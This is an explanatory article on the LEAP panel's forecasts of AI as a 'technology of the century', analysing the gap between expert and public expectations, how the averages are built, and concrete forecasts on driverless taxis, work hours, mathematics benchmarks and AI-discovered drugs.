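# Expert and public forecasts of AI as a transformative technology, and what explains the gap

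## What is being forecast, and by whom

In 2025 a panel of experts gave artificial intelligence (AI), on average, a 63% chance of mattering at least as much by 2040 as electricity or the automobile, while a sample of the American public gave it 43% (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict the future, runs the panel, known as LEAP. Since June 2025 the institute's staff have asked the panel a new set of questions about AI roughly once a month.

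Researchers have polled specialists about the future of AI for more than a decade, often to learn when machines might match human abilities. The LEAP question is instead about how much AI will have changed society by a fixed date, compared with the great inventions of the past. The comparison makes the question vivid but also open to interpretation. A twenty-point difference between two groups could reflect different expectations about AI, different ideas of what "as much as electricity" means, or who happened to be in each group.

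### The Technological Richter Scale

The Technological Richter Scale comes from *On the Edge* (2024), by the American statistician and writer Nate Silver. Silver borrowed two features from the scale that Charles Richter devised for earthquakes in 1935. Richter's scale is logarithmic, so each whole step up is a tenfold increase, and earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each step. Silver's scale treats inventions the same way. Level 1 is a half-formed idea in the shower, level 2 is a method of brining chicken that only one family uses, level 3 is a patent or prototype, and level 4 is a product that somebody pays for.

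LEAP's researchers dropped those four levels and offered respondents the remaining six, with these examples:

| Level | Rank | Effect | LEAP's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Technology of the month | Sells well and matters within its category | A leading brand of windshield wipers |
| 6 | Technology of the year | Disrupts its field, with some ripples beyond it | The VCR |
| 7 | Technology of the decade | Measurably affects daily life | Credit cards, social media |
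| 8 | Technology of the century | Disrupts society broadly | Electricity, automobiles |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium | Alters the course of human history | Agriculture, the wheel, the Industrial Revolution |
| 10 | Epoch-defining event | Alters the fate of the planet | The rise of humans |

Each respondent divided 100% among the six levels, according to where AI might stand at the end of 2040.

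The tenfold step in importance from one level to the next, such as from Level 7 to Level 8, is a metaphor, because nobody has a unit for impact on society. Murphy and colleagues call the scale only "roughly logarithmic". In practice, people have to place AI by asking which examples it will resemble, so their answers depend heavily on the examples, and reasonable people disagree about those. Silver lists the internet at Level 8 beside electricity and the car, but LEAP's researchers left it out of their wording. Silver also puts the blockchain, the technology behind Bitcoin, in the 7s. The blogger thezvi, in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, polled readers on that and lowered it to a low 6 at best, while allowing that credit cards and mobile phones might deserve an 8.

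A bigger problem is that people disagree about whether Level 8 would be an enormous outcome or a disappointing one. When GPT-4 was the standard of comparison, thezvi argued that AI would reach Level 8 even if the models never got much better, because people would make full use of what already existed. In that account, "only internet big" is the scenario in which AI fizzles. The average member of the public in LEAP thought Level 8 or higher was less likely than not.

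Murphy and colleagues told respondents that the question would never be officially resolved, because it is inherently subjective. They offered prizes for the most thoughtful written reasons.

### General-purpose technologies

Electricity is also the textbook case of a general-purpose technology, a term that Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg established in a 1995 paper. Such a technology spreads to most sectors of the economy, keeps improving, and makes further inventions easier. The economists' term differs from "technology of the century" because it describes how a technology spreads through an economy, while Silver ranks the size of the effect.

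Silver places nuclear weapons at Level 9, alongside fire and the printing press, even though they have one purpose and no sector of the ordinary economy runs on them. He concedes that they are "something of an odd case" but defends the ranking on expected value, because they were the first invention that could destroy humanity. His ranking therefore counts what a technology might do, weighted by its likelihood, as well as what it has done. LEAP's examples include no technology ranked for what it might do, so a respondent who fears an AI catastrophe but doubts it will happen by 2040 has to decide for themselves whether the danger counts as impact.

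The economic historian Alexander Field offered the felt-tipped pen as an example of a general-purpose technology of little consequence. People use it in every kind of workplace, but it has done next to nothing for productivity. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey quote and reject Field's example in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*. One of their six characteristics of a general-purpose technology is that it has no close substitutes, and the pen has many. The pen also does poorly on two of the three standard criteria, since it has not improved much over time and few inventions depend on it, so it counts as general-purpose only if the term means no more than "used everywhere".

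Even so, Bekar and colleagues still support Field's broader point. They insist on defining these technologies by their technical traits rather than their economic effects, so a surge in productivity is a possible consequence but not part of the definition. They also stress that potential isn't enough. In their account, hydrogen fuel cells have many of the traits needed for a general-purpose technology, but engineers have not made them efficient enough to spread. The electronic computer clearly did not qualify in 1950 and clearly did by 1990, but there is no obvious date when it crossed over. Somebody can therefore believe that AI has the potential to become a general-purpose technology like electricity and still doubt that it will become one by the end of 2040, when the forecast period ends.

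### Capability, diffusion, impact and approval

Driverless taxis illustrate the difference between a technology's capability (what it can do), its diffusion (how widely it is used) and its impact. By the spring of 2025, Waymo's cars were capable of carrying paying passengers around parts of Phoenix and San Francisco with nobody at the wheel. Their diffusion was still limited, since Murphy and colleagues estimated that such cars provided about 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. Their impact is their effect on things like drivers' wages, road deaths and the layout of cities. With so small a share of trips, even cars that drive very well can't have a large impact on the whole country.

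LEAP's researchers sort their questions along these lines. In one question, they give respondents three scenarios for AI in 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress, and tell them to judge capabilities, "not adoption", since regulation, social norms or slow integration could keep AI from doing work it is able to do. Another question is about diffusion, measured as the share of American working hours in which people use generative AI. The Technological Richter Scale question is about impact.

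A person can therefore expect very impressive capabilities by 2030 and only a Level 7 in 2040 without contradiction. How natural that combination seems depends partly on whether one thinks society adapts to whatever technology makes possible (technological determinism) or groups and institutions decide how much effect an invention has (social constructivism).

Silver's levels measure the size of a technology's effects, not whether they are good or bad, so of two people who both put AI at 10, one may look forward to it and the other dread it. In his book, AI taking the dominant position on Earth away from humans would count as a 10. His chart of good and bad outcomes at each level gives even odds of a very good result and a very bad one for AI at Level 10; thezvi thinks the odds are worse than that.

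LEAP asked respondents to judge AI's "net impact" on human society, which is slightly ambiguous. The level descriptions suggest that "net" means overall. But a respondent could read it as benefits minus harms, in which case someone who expected huge gains and equally huge damage could reasonably choose a low level.

In the spring of 2026, LEAP's researchers asked experts and the public how they expected AI to affect the United States over the next 20 years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 57.5% of experts and 42.0% of the public expected a somewhat or very positive effect. These figures are the shares of people who chose a favourable answer, while the similar figures from the year before, 63% and 43%, are average probabilities that AI will have a large effect, for better or worse.

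### Experts, superforecasters and the public

LEAP's experts are people a policymaker might consult. Murphy and colleagues counted 339 who completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. The researchers found the computer scientists mainly through citation counts and top-rated conference papers, and the economists through their publications, conferences on AI and an existing panel of prominent economists. They drew the industry group from contributors to leading models and employees of well-funded AI companies, and the policy group from research staff at places such as Brookings and RAND. Policy specialists are the largest group, but the researchers weight the four fields equally when computing averages.

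LEAP defines expertise broadly enough that a labour economist who has never trained a model can qualify. Most earlier surveys recruited researchers who had published at the leading AI conferences. The best known of these, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), run by the research group AI Impacts, still does. The "experts" in one survey can therefore be rather different people from those in another.

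The panel's 60 superforecasters earned that name through accurate forecasts on subjects other than AI. Most finished in the top 2% for accuracy in at least one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services. The rest did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Superforecasters usually have no special knowledge of AI, so they are useful as a third group that shows what careful outsiders expect when experts and the public disagree.

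The public group consists of about 1,400 Americans. Most had already taken part in demanding studies for the Forecasting Research Institute, some of which ran for weeks, and the researchers picked them because they had been unusually engaged. To fill gaps, the researchers recruited additional Republicans over 50 and people whose education ended with high school. They then weighted the answers to match the US population by age, gender, race and ethnicity, income, education and party. The median member of this group spent 29 minutes on a survey, which is long for an opinion poll. Unlike the public group, the experts come from several continents, though about two thirds of those who answered the first survey live in North America.

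### Reading the percentages

The headline figures are for Level 8 *or higher*. They add up three separate answers:

P(Level 8 or higher) = P(Level 8) + P(Level 9) + P(Level 10)

In 2025 the experts gave 63% to Level 8 or higher and 32% to Level 9 or higher, which leaves 31% for exactly Level 8. The public gave 43% and 22%, which leaves 21% for exactly Level 8.

When LEAP's researchers repeated the question in April and May 2026, experts gave a 70% chance to Level 8 or higher, up from 63%. The Forecasting Research Institute reported a 35% chance for Level 8, but that figure excludes the 24% experts gave to Level 9 and the 11% they gave to Level 10, so it can't be compared with the earlier 63%. The figure for exactly Level 8 can even fall because people have become more impressed with AI, if they move probability from Level 8 to a higher level.

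The other trap lies in how a group's answers become one number. For most questions Murphy and colleagues report the median, the answer of the person in the middle when everyone stands in order. When they write that the median expert expects people to use generative AI in 18% of American working hours by 2030, each expert has named a value that the outcome is equally likely to exceed or fall short of, and 18% is the middle one of those values. For the Technological Richter Scale they use the mean, the ordinary average. The reason is arithmetical. Suppose three people spread their bets over Level 7, Level 8 and Level 9 like this:

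| | Level 7 | Level 8 | Level 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Person B | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Person C | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Mean | 33⅓% | 33⅓% | 33⅓% |

The medians add up to 30%, so they are unusable as a forecast. The means add up to 100%, as they should, but a few people with extreme views can shift them noticeably. For example, the experts' mean probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 was 23%, compared with a median of 20%, because a minority gave answers of 50% or more.

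A mean of 63% also does not imply that 63% of experts believe AI will reach Level 8. The mean would be the same if everyone answered 63% or if half answered 100% and half answered 26%.

The Forecasting Research Institute also condenses each person's six probabilities into an expected level by multiplying each level by its probability and adding the results. Among experts who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06. This measure is useful for tracking change, but it can hide what people believe. Someone who gives even odds to Level 6 and Level 10 has an expected level of 8, the same as electricity, while considering Level 8 impossible. If each step really were a tenfold increase in impact, that person's expected *impact* would be near Level 9.7, because Level 10 would account for almost all of it.

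The level a person considers most likely is also not a safe guide to the rest of their forecast. Somebody who puts 40% on Level 7 ("technology of the decade"), 30% on Level 8, 20% on Level 9 and 10% on Level 10 considers Level 7 the most likely, but still gives AI a 60% chance of being at least a technology of the century.

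## The LEAP question on AI as a technology of the century

Murphy and colleagues asked the question about electricity and the automobile near the end of LEAP's first survey, in summer 2025, after questions about mathematics problems, driverless taxis, jobs and the general pace of AI progress. They had built the panel mainly for forecasts that somebody can eventually check, and some of their precautions for those forecasts don't work on a question about how important AI will be.

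### How the panel makes a forecast

Each survey has five or six questions. Panelists read background material on each one, usually including the latest figure, then give a forecast and explain it in writing. Before forecasting how AI would do on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, they read that the best system had solved 19% of them by April 2025. They also read how difficult the problems were and who would decide the outcome. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey and the median superforecaster spent 90. Over the first three surveys, panelists wrote 1.7 million words explaining their forecasts, about a million of them from the public.

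Experts receive about $167 for each survey, superforecasters about $83 and members of the public $8. On questions with a checkable answer, panelists can also win prizes for accuracy, which the researchers calculate with a proper scoring rule. This is a formula under which people do best, on average, by reporting what they really believe. Suppose the penalty is the square of the error, and a panelist thinks an event has a 70% chance of happening. If she reports 0.7, her expected penalty is

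0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

If she exaggerates to 0.9, the expected penalty rises to 0.25, and it also rises to 0.25 if she retreats to 0.5.

No such rule can work for the Technological Richter Scale question, because nobody will ever resolve it. The only extra money on offer was ten $200 prizes for written reasons across the whole survey, and a panelist could in principle win one with a strong argument for a number she didn't believe. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes use a forecasting survey to "express their preferences", and panelists who did so on this question faced no financial penalty.

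The question appeared only in the first of the three surveys, so no more than the panel's 339 experts could have answered it.

### The wording

Panelists gave the probability of AI achieving different "levels of net impact on human society" at the end of 2040. They had to judge those levels "as compared to the impact of past technological events".

The headline figure depends on the boundary between Level 7 and Level 8. The researchers defined Level 7 as technology that "measurably impacts daily lives" and Level 8 as technology that is "broadly disruptive in society". These descriptions overlap. Many people would call social media broadly disruptive, but it was one of the two examples for Level 7. Respondents who were unsure where to draw the line had to judge whether AI will be more like social media or the electricity grid.

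Panelists got two sentences of background on Silver's book and the logarithmic idea. These did not state where AI already stood on the scale in 2025, and panelists disagreed about this in their written reasons. Many who gave high forecasts thought AI had already reached Level 7, and a few argued for Level 8, while many who gave low forecasts put it at 5 or 6. A forecast of Level 7 for 2040 could therefore mean a tenfold increase in importance to a panelist who put AI at Level 6 in 2025, but no increase to one who thought it was already at Level 7.

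The Technological Richter Scale question asked panelists for their own probabilities for what AI will do, which makes it in one respect easier to interpret than the question before it. That question asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each of the three progress scenarios in 2030, so the answers are, strictly, forecasts of a vote. A panelist who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, should have answered 20% for rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios themselves. It corrected both the report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers pointed out the difference.

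### The answers in 2025

Murphy and colleagues report that experts gave a 63% chance to Level 8 or higher and a 16% chance to Level 6 or lower, which would make AI no more important than the VCR. That leaves 21% for Level 7. The experts' answers were therefore centred on Level 8, with a lot of probability on either side. The public's answers were centred on Level 7, and the superforecasters' were in between.

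The two groups agreed closely on one thing, which is easy to miss in the published percentages. Divide each group's chance of Level 9 or higher by its chance of Level 8 or higher:

Experts: 32 ÷ 63 = 51%

Public: 22 ÷ 43 = 51%

Both groups, on average, treated it as a coin toss whether AI would go on to rival agriculture or the Industrial Revolution, supposing that it at least matched electricity. They disagreed about whether it would match electricity in the first place. (These are ratios of group averages, so they don't describe how any particular person reasoned.)

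The public was about a third less likely than the experts to expect AI to reach Level 8 or higher, and also about a third less likely to expect Level 9 or higher. This counts against the idea that the gap exists mainly because ordinary people find talk of superhuman machines far-fetched, since their doubts should then be strongest at the top of the scale. An explanation of the gap mainly needs to account for why so many people expect AI to reach only the level of credit cards and social media, or lower.

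### The repeat in 2026

LEAP's researchers asked the question again between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The probability experts gave to Level 8 or higher rose to 70%. Superforecasters gave it 65.5%, made up of 34% for Level 8, 23% for Level 9 and 8.5% for Level 10.

| Average probability | Level 7 or lower | Level 8 | Level 9 or 10 | Level 8 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, 2025 | 37% | 31% | 32% | 63% |
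| Public, 2025 | 57% | 21% | 22% | 43% |
| Experts, 2026 | 30% | 35% | 35% | 70% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 34.5% | 34% | 31.5% | 65.5% |

In its account of the repeat, the Forecasting Research Institute describes the public as "meaningfully more conservative" and gives its average expected level, without a percentage for each level. The averages for all three groups are these:

| Average expected level | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
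|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |
| Experts minus public | 0.68 | 0.81 | +0.13 |

The gap between experts and the public grew by almost a fifth in nine months. The superforecasters, who are not AI specialists, moved the most. In 2025 they were almost exactly halfway between the other two groups. By the following spring they were much closer to the experts, 0.17 below them and 0.64 above the public.

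The experts' and superforecasters' averages come from the 264 of them who answered both times, so new panelists can't account for the rise. About 15% (roughly 40 people) raised their forecast by more than one full level, and 11% (roughly 29) lowered it by more than one. These are large revisions over nine months for a forecast about 2040. Some people no doubt had good reasons, but with no baseline and a fuzzy boundary between levels, others may have kept the same view of AI and read the scale differently the second time. Most of these movements cancelled out, leaving a modest rise in the average.

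Among the experts who answered twice, the share who considered Level 8 the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters most often chose Level 7 in 2025 (38%) and Level 8 in 2026 (43%).

### Where the experts' rise came from

The institute introduced these results by saying that experts and superforecasters now gave more weight to the higher levels, "more akin to a 'technology of the millennium'". That is only a small part of the change among experts, whose probability of Level 9 or higher rose from 32% to 35%. A larger shift seems to have occurred near the bottom of the scale, and simple arithmetic gives an estimate of its size.

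Because the scale starts at 5, a person's expected level equals 5 plus the chance of clearing each step above it:

Expected level = 5 + P(6 or higher) + P(7 or higher) + P(8 or higher) + P(9 or higher) + P(10)

For experts in 2026, the last three terms are 0.70, 0.35 and 0.11. The whole sum has to equal 8.06, so the chances of reaching Level 6 and of reaching Level 7 must add up to 1.90. That is 0.10 short of the 2 they would add up to if experts had been certain that AI would reach Level 7. Probability on Level 6 counts once towards this shortfall, because Level 6 is one step below Level 7, and probability on Level 5 counts twice. So the experts' total for Levels 5 and 6 was between 5% and 10%, down from 16% the year before.

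This is an estimate, because the average level comes from returning panelists and the percentages for each level come from all participants. Still, it suggests that the experts became more confident that AI won't be minor, but only slightly more inclined to think it will be one of the greatest inventions ever.

The same method gives rough estimates for the public in both years. In 2025 the public must have put at least 23% on Levels 5 and 6, if its average level of 7.18 fairly represents the whole group. Experts gave those two levels only 16%, so the gap between the groups extended all the way down the scale. In 2026 the public's average rose by 0.07, equivalent to moving seven percentage points of probability up one level. If no probability moved down elsewhere on the scale, the public's forecast for Level 8 or higher must have ended up between 43% and 50%. The experts' lead on the headline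 measure would then be between 20 and 27 points, which means it probably grew but may not have changed.

### What experts may have in mind

In the same 2026 survey, LEAP's researchers asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). They defined it as a commercially available system that can outperform nearly all human professionals at 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed and, assuming they did, a 25% chance that this would happen by 2039. Multiplying the two gives about a 20% chance by 2039, well below the 70% that experts gave to Level 8 or higher by 2040 and the 35% they gave to Level 9 or higher.

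That multiplication is only rough, because it combines medians and compares the result with means, but the difference is too large for that to explain. Many experts evidently expect AI to match electricity without first being able to replace office workers in general, presumably because they think less capable systems will be enough once people use them widely.

Level 10 is harder to interpret because either a global catastrophe or a golden age would qualify. The next LEAP survey, which closed in June 2026, included forecasts of an AI-related disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert's chance of such a disaster by 2050 is 1% if AI capabilities progress slowly until 2030, and 5% if they progress rapidly. In the earlier survey, experts gave Level 10 a mean chance of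 11% by 2040. This again compares a mean with medians, and a few very worried people can raise a mean. Even so, most of that 11% probably reflects outcomes other than mass death.

The next survey covered benefits. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects advanced economies to be growing by 5% a year in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with about 2% over the past two decades. Yet forecasters expected people around the world to rate their lives about the same as now, with a median forecast for 2040 of around 5.5 or 5.6 out of 10 in most groups and scenarios, against 5.44 in 2025. A panelist who holds both views could reasonably choose a high level or a low one, depending on how she interprets "net impact".

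Neither of these later accounts includes another repeat of the Technological Richter Scale question.

### Averages on a roughly logarithmic scale

It is tempting to read 8.06 as "slightly more important than electricity", but an average level is not an average impact.

If each step were a tenfold increase, the difference of 0.68 levels in 2025 would mean that experts expected AI to matter about 4.8 times (10^0.68) as much as the public did. The difference of 0.81 levels in 2026 would mean about 6.5 times as much.

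Now take the same experts and average the impacts themselves. Count a Level 8 technology as 1 unit of impact, a Level 9 technology as 10 and a Level 10 technology as 100. The experts' 2026 answers give

0.35 × 1 + 0.24 × 10 + 0.11 × 100 = 13.75

plus a negligible amount from the lower levels. An impact of 13.75 units is equivalent to about Level 9.1. So identical answers put AI either next to electricity or slightly above the Industrial Revolution, depending on what one averages. Level 10 supplies 11 of the 13.75 units, or 80% of the total, although experts gave it only an 11% chance. If they had given it 8% and moved the other three points to Level 9, the total would have dropped by a fifth, while the average level would have dropped by just 0.03.

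Neither result measures anything, because the tenfold step is only a metaphor. The average level is more practical in that a few people who are sure of Level 10 can't dominate it. But averaging the levels requires assuming that the step from windshield wipers to the VCR counts for as much as the step from the Industrial Revolution to the rise of humans.

In 2025, experts gave a higher chance than the public to reaching each of Levels 7, 8 and 9, though the Level 7 comparison relies on the estimate above. These comparisons hold however far apart the levels are, so it is safe to say that experts expected more impact. The size of the difference, 0.68, would change with the spacing.

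It is even less certain that the gap has grown. Much of the experts' rise seems to have come from moving away from Levels 5 and 6. Someone who sees little difference between a VCR and a credit card, and cares mainly about whether AI will rival electricity, would discount that part of the change and look instead at the experts' lead on Level 8 or higher, which may have stayed at 20 points.

### Twenty points or thirty

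Many readers will have seen this result in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). In its chapter on public opinion, LEAP's experts are 30 points ahead of the public on this question, but Murphy and colleagues' figures are only 20 points apart.

The likeliest explanation is in the title of Stanford's chart, which contains the words "median predictions". Murphy and colleagues used means so that the six levels would add up to 100%, but Stanford HAI's row is for "level 8+", which is a single number for each person, so the median is a perfectly respectable choice. It is just a different statistic. With invented answers from five experts and five members of the public, it is easy to see how both gaps can be correct:

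| Chance of Level 8 or higher | Individual answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five experts | 20%, 50%, 75%, 80%, 90% | 63% | 75% |
| Five members of the public | 10%, 20%, 45%, 60%, 80% | 43% | 45% |
| Gap | | 20 points | 30 points |

In this example, one very sceptical expert pulls the experts' mean well below their median. The real answers must be skewed in a similar way. Either the typical expert was more confident than the experts' mean of 63%, with a minority of doubters lowering the average, or the typical member of the public was less confident than the public's mean of 43%, with a minority of believers raising it, or both. The typical expert and the typical member of the public were therefore further apart than the means suggest. The 30-point gap is the difference between the medians, not between LEAP's two means.

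Stanford HAI's description of the question is harder to defend. In the text beside the chart, its researchers write that experts see "a high likelihood of a transformative technological event occurring (+30)". LEAP asked panelists how much AI would have changed society by the end of 2040, not whether an event would occur. A technology can reach Level 8 without a single transformative event. Electricity and the automobile did so over decades, through the spread of power lines, roads, factories and suburbs.

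The phrase "transformative technological event" probably comes partly from LEAP's own wording, which mentions "past technological events" and calls Level 10 an "epoch-defining event". But a reader of a report on AI will most likely take it to mean a sudden breakthrough, such as the arrival of a superhuman machine. That is much closer to Level 10, to which experts gave 11% in 2026, than to Level 8 or higher. The "+30" is also easy to misread, because it is the difference between the two groups' forecasts and doesn't show how likely either group thought the outcome was.

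The same chapter contains a clearer error. According to its highlights, experts expect generative AI to assist 80% of American work hours by 2030, but the figure is 18% in the body of the chapter and in LEAP's own report.

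## Concrete forecasts: where the public expects less, and where it expects more

The Technological Richter Scale question is one of 14 that Murphy and colleagues used to compare how much progress experts and the public expect. Ten of the other 13 are about things people can count or check, such as taxi rides, drug sales or scores on a mathematics test, so panelists didn't have to decide what "impact" means.

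On many of these questions, each panelist gave several forecasts. For example, they forecast the share of American ride-hailing trips that would be in driverless cars in 2027 and in 2030. For each year they gave three values, which they thought the true share had a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. The 14 questions yield 68 forecasts in all. The public expected less progress than the experts in 48 of them (71%) and more in 14 (21%). The groups did not differ significantly in the other 6 (9%).

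Counting this way requires deciding which direction counts as progress on each question. Murphy and colleagues treated more use, more investment, higher test scores and fewer lasting weaknesses in AI systems as progress. They left out employment forecasts because it's unclear whether faster progress would mean more jobs or fewer.

The 68 forecasts are far from independent. Five questions (on mathematics, drugs, electricity, working hours and AI companions) supply 45 of them, because each covers three years with three values per year. The Technological Richter Scale supplies one. The 71% therefore depends partly on which questions covered the most years.

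### What "16% more likely" means

To measure the size of the differences, Murphy and colleagues used Cliff's delta, which comes from pairing every expert with every member of the public and checking whose forecast is higher:

Cliff's delta = P(expert is higher) − P(member of the public is higher)

Suppose five members of the public forecast 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 30% for some quantity, and five experts forecast 4%, 12%, 18%, 30% and 40%. Pairing each member of the public with each expert gives 25 pairs.

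| Expert's forecast | Public forecasts below it | Public forecasts above it | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 12% | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 18% | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 30% | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 40% | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 10 | 1 |

Cliff's delta is 14/25 − 10/25 = 0.16, or 16%, which is also LEAP's overall figure for experts and the public. With ties split evenly, a delta of 16% means that the expert has the higher forecast in 58% of pairs and the member of the public in 42%.

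Murphy and colleagues write that a random expert is 16% more likely to predict faster progress "than would be expected by random chance", which is correct because 58% is 16% more than 50%. Stanford HAI reports that experts are "16% more likely than the public" to predict faster progress. This understates the difference, since with a 58–42 split the expert is 38% more likely than the member of the public to have the higher forecast. Stanford HAI's researchers also write that the public expects slower progress 71% of the time when the groups diverge, but 71% is the share of all 68 forecasts. Among the 62 on which the groups diverged, the share is 77%.

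Cliff's delta doesn't measure how far apart forecasts are, so the 16% also doesn't mean that experts' forecasts are 16% higher. If the most bullish expert in the example had answered 90% instead of 40%, delta would still be 0.16.

A 58–42 split is modest, partly because it pools questions on which experts gave higher forecasts with questions on which they gave lower ones. But the groups overlap heavily even where they differ most clearly. On working hours in 2030 the delta is 0.29, so the member of the public still has the higher forecast in more than a third of pairs. On some of the 48 forecasts where the public "expected less", the two groups barely differ. The delta for the low value of driverless trips in 2027 is only 0.085, roughly a 54–46 split. This difference is statistically significant because the samples are large. The second survey alone had 277 experts and 1,022 members of the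 public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025).

### Work, taxis and mathematics

These are the median central forecasts on six questions where the public expected less:

| Forecast | Starting level | Experts | Public | Public's expected rise as a share of the experts' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US working hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 2% | 18% | 10% | 50% |
| US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars, 2030 | 0.27% | 20% | 12% | 59% |
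| Best AI score on FrontierMath, 2030 | 19% | 75% | 50% | 55% |
| Physics, materials science and medical papers that mention AI methods in the abstract, 2030 | 3% | about 30% | about 21% | 67% |
| Yearly private investment in AI, 2030 | $130 billion | $260 billion | $183 billion | 41% |
| US adults using AI for companionship daily, 2040 | 6% | 30% | 20% | 58% |

The public expects AI to grow a great deal on all of these measures, but typically two fifths to two thirds as much as experts expect.

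The disagreement about driverless taxis looks even smaller in terms of growth rates. Their share of trips was 0.27% at the end of 2024. To reach 20% by the end of 2030, it would have to multiply by about 2.05 every year, compared with 1.88 to reach the public's forecast of 12%. One panelist with a high forecast started from Waymo's fleet of 1,500 cars, extended its planned growth of 2.3 times a year, and arrived at 104,000 cars and 18% of American rides by the end of 2030. Someone who accepted nearly all of that reasoning but assumed slightly slower growth could arrive at the public's number.

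The superforecasters' median for driverless trips was 8%, so the public was closer to them than the experts were. Those who gave low forecasts worried mainly that success in Phoenix might not carry over to cities with snow, ice and more awkward streets. But on FrontierMath, the superforecasters were closer to the experts. Of the experts, 23% expected AI to score at least 90% by the end of 2030, which would leave the test little room to measure further progress. Only 6% of the public expected this.

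The forecasts of working hours have a wider spread. The middle half of the experts answered between 9% and 30%, and the middle half of the public between 5% and 23%, so at least a quarter of the public gave a higher figure than the typical expert. The quantity is also hard to define. One panelist asked how to count a legal brief that used to take five hours and that AI can produce in 30 minutes. If it counts as 30 minutes, better AI could lower the share of hours it assists, and someone who expects a lot from the technology could give a low forecast.

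Stanford HAI misprints the experts' forecast as 80%, which makes this eight-point gap appear to be 70 points. The body of the same chapter also gives 18% for 2027, but the LEAP median for that year is 8%.

### Drug sales: the gap changes direction

LEAP's researchers also asked how much of the sales revenue from recently approved American drugs would come from drugs discovered with AI. A drug counted as recent if it won approval in the year before the date in question, and as AI-discovered if its discovery depended on AI techniques that didn't exist before 2023.

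For 2027 the median member of the public forecast 2.5% and the median expert 1.6%. For 2040 the public forecast 15% and the experts 25%. Cliff's delta shows the reversal happening step by step, with positive numbers where experts were higher:

| | Low value | Central value | High value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | −0.26 | −0.19 | −0.09 |
| 2030 | −0.14 | −0.04 | +0.06 |
| 2040 | +0.12 | +0.28 | +0.37 |

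Only the central and high values for 2030 show no significant difference between the two groups. This question therefore accounts for four of the 14 forecasts on which the public expected more progress, three of the 48 on which it expected less, and two of the six with no significant difference.

The long approval process helps explain the experts' low numbers for 2027. One expert pointed out that the median drug takes more than ten years to get through it, and that no AI-discovered drug seemed to have started Phase III, the last and largest stage of clinical trials, at the time. The median expert's low estimate for 2027 was zero. Approval times are less of an obstacle for the 2040 forecast. One panelist reasoned that about 9% of drugs entering trials were already AI-discovered, so AI-discovered drugs should make up a little over 9% of approvals ten years later. Others thought that every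 drug company would be using AI by 2040.

A member of the public who had never thought about Phase III trials would have had less reason to give such a low forecast for 2027. That would explain why the public's forecast was higher than the experts' for 2027, but not why it was lower for 2040. Another possibility is that the public's answers vary less with the date. Between 2027 and 2040, the experts' median rises almost sixteenfold and the public's sixfold. Forecasts that rise less steeply will tend to be above the experts' at the start and below them at the end.

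The superforecasters' median for 2040 was 45%, well above the experts'. High hopes for AI in medicine evidently don't require a career in AI.

### The other reversals

The most surprising reversal is that the public gave a higher forecast than experts did for LEAP's "rapid progress" scenario, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans in most domains by 2030. In this scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outperforms every freelance software engineer and does years of research in months. The average member of the public gave the scenario 26%, the average expert 23% and the average superforecaster 14%, though strictly these are forecasts of what share of panelists will choose it.

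Set beside the Technological Richter Scale, these answers help to locate the disagreement. Suppose for simplicity that rapid progress by 2030 would guarantee Level 8 or higher by 2040. Then 26 points of the public's 43% come from rapid progress, leaving 17 points for the other 74% of cases. For the experts, 23 points of the 63% come from rapid progress, leaving 40 points for the other 77%:

Public: 17 ÷ 74 = 23%

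Experts: 40 ÷ 77 = 52%

By this rough estimate, experts think AI has about an even chance of rivalling electricity *without* rapid progress, while the public puts the chance below one in four. The estimate assumes that rapid progress would guarantee an impact that large, and the public may not believe this. Perhaps many people think that AI could write prizewinning novels in 2030 and still not change society much by 2040. A later survey offers some support for that. When LEAP's researchers asked in June and July 2026 about deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050, the median expert forecast 1.65 million if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. The public also expected fewer deaths with rapid progress, but the Forecasting Research Institute reports a smaller difference between the two scenarios. Either way, the public seems to doubt how much AI will change the world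 more than how capable it could become.

The public expected less use of AI than experts did, but also fewer obstacles to its adoption. LEAP's researchers asked both groups what percentage of expert panelists would say in 2030 that various problems had significantly slowed adoption. For the difficulty of fitting AI into a company's existing systems and routines, the median expert answered 40% and the median member of the public 20%. For unreliable AI, the figures were 40% and 25%. The two groups gave similar answers for the other seven obstacles.

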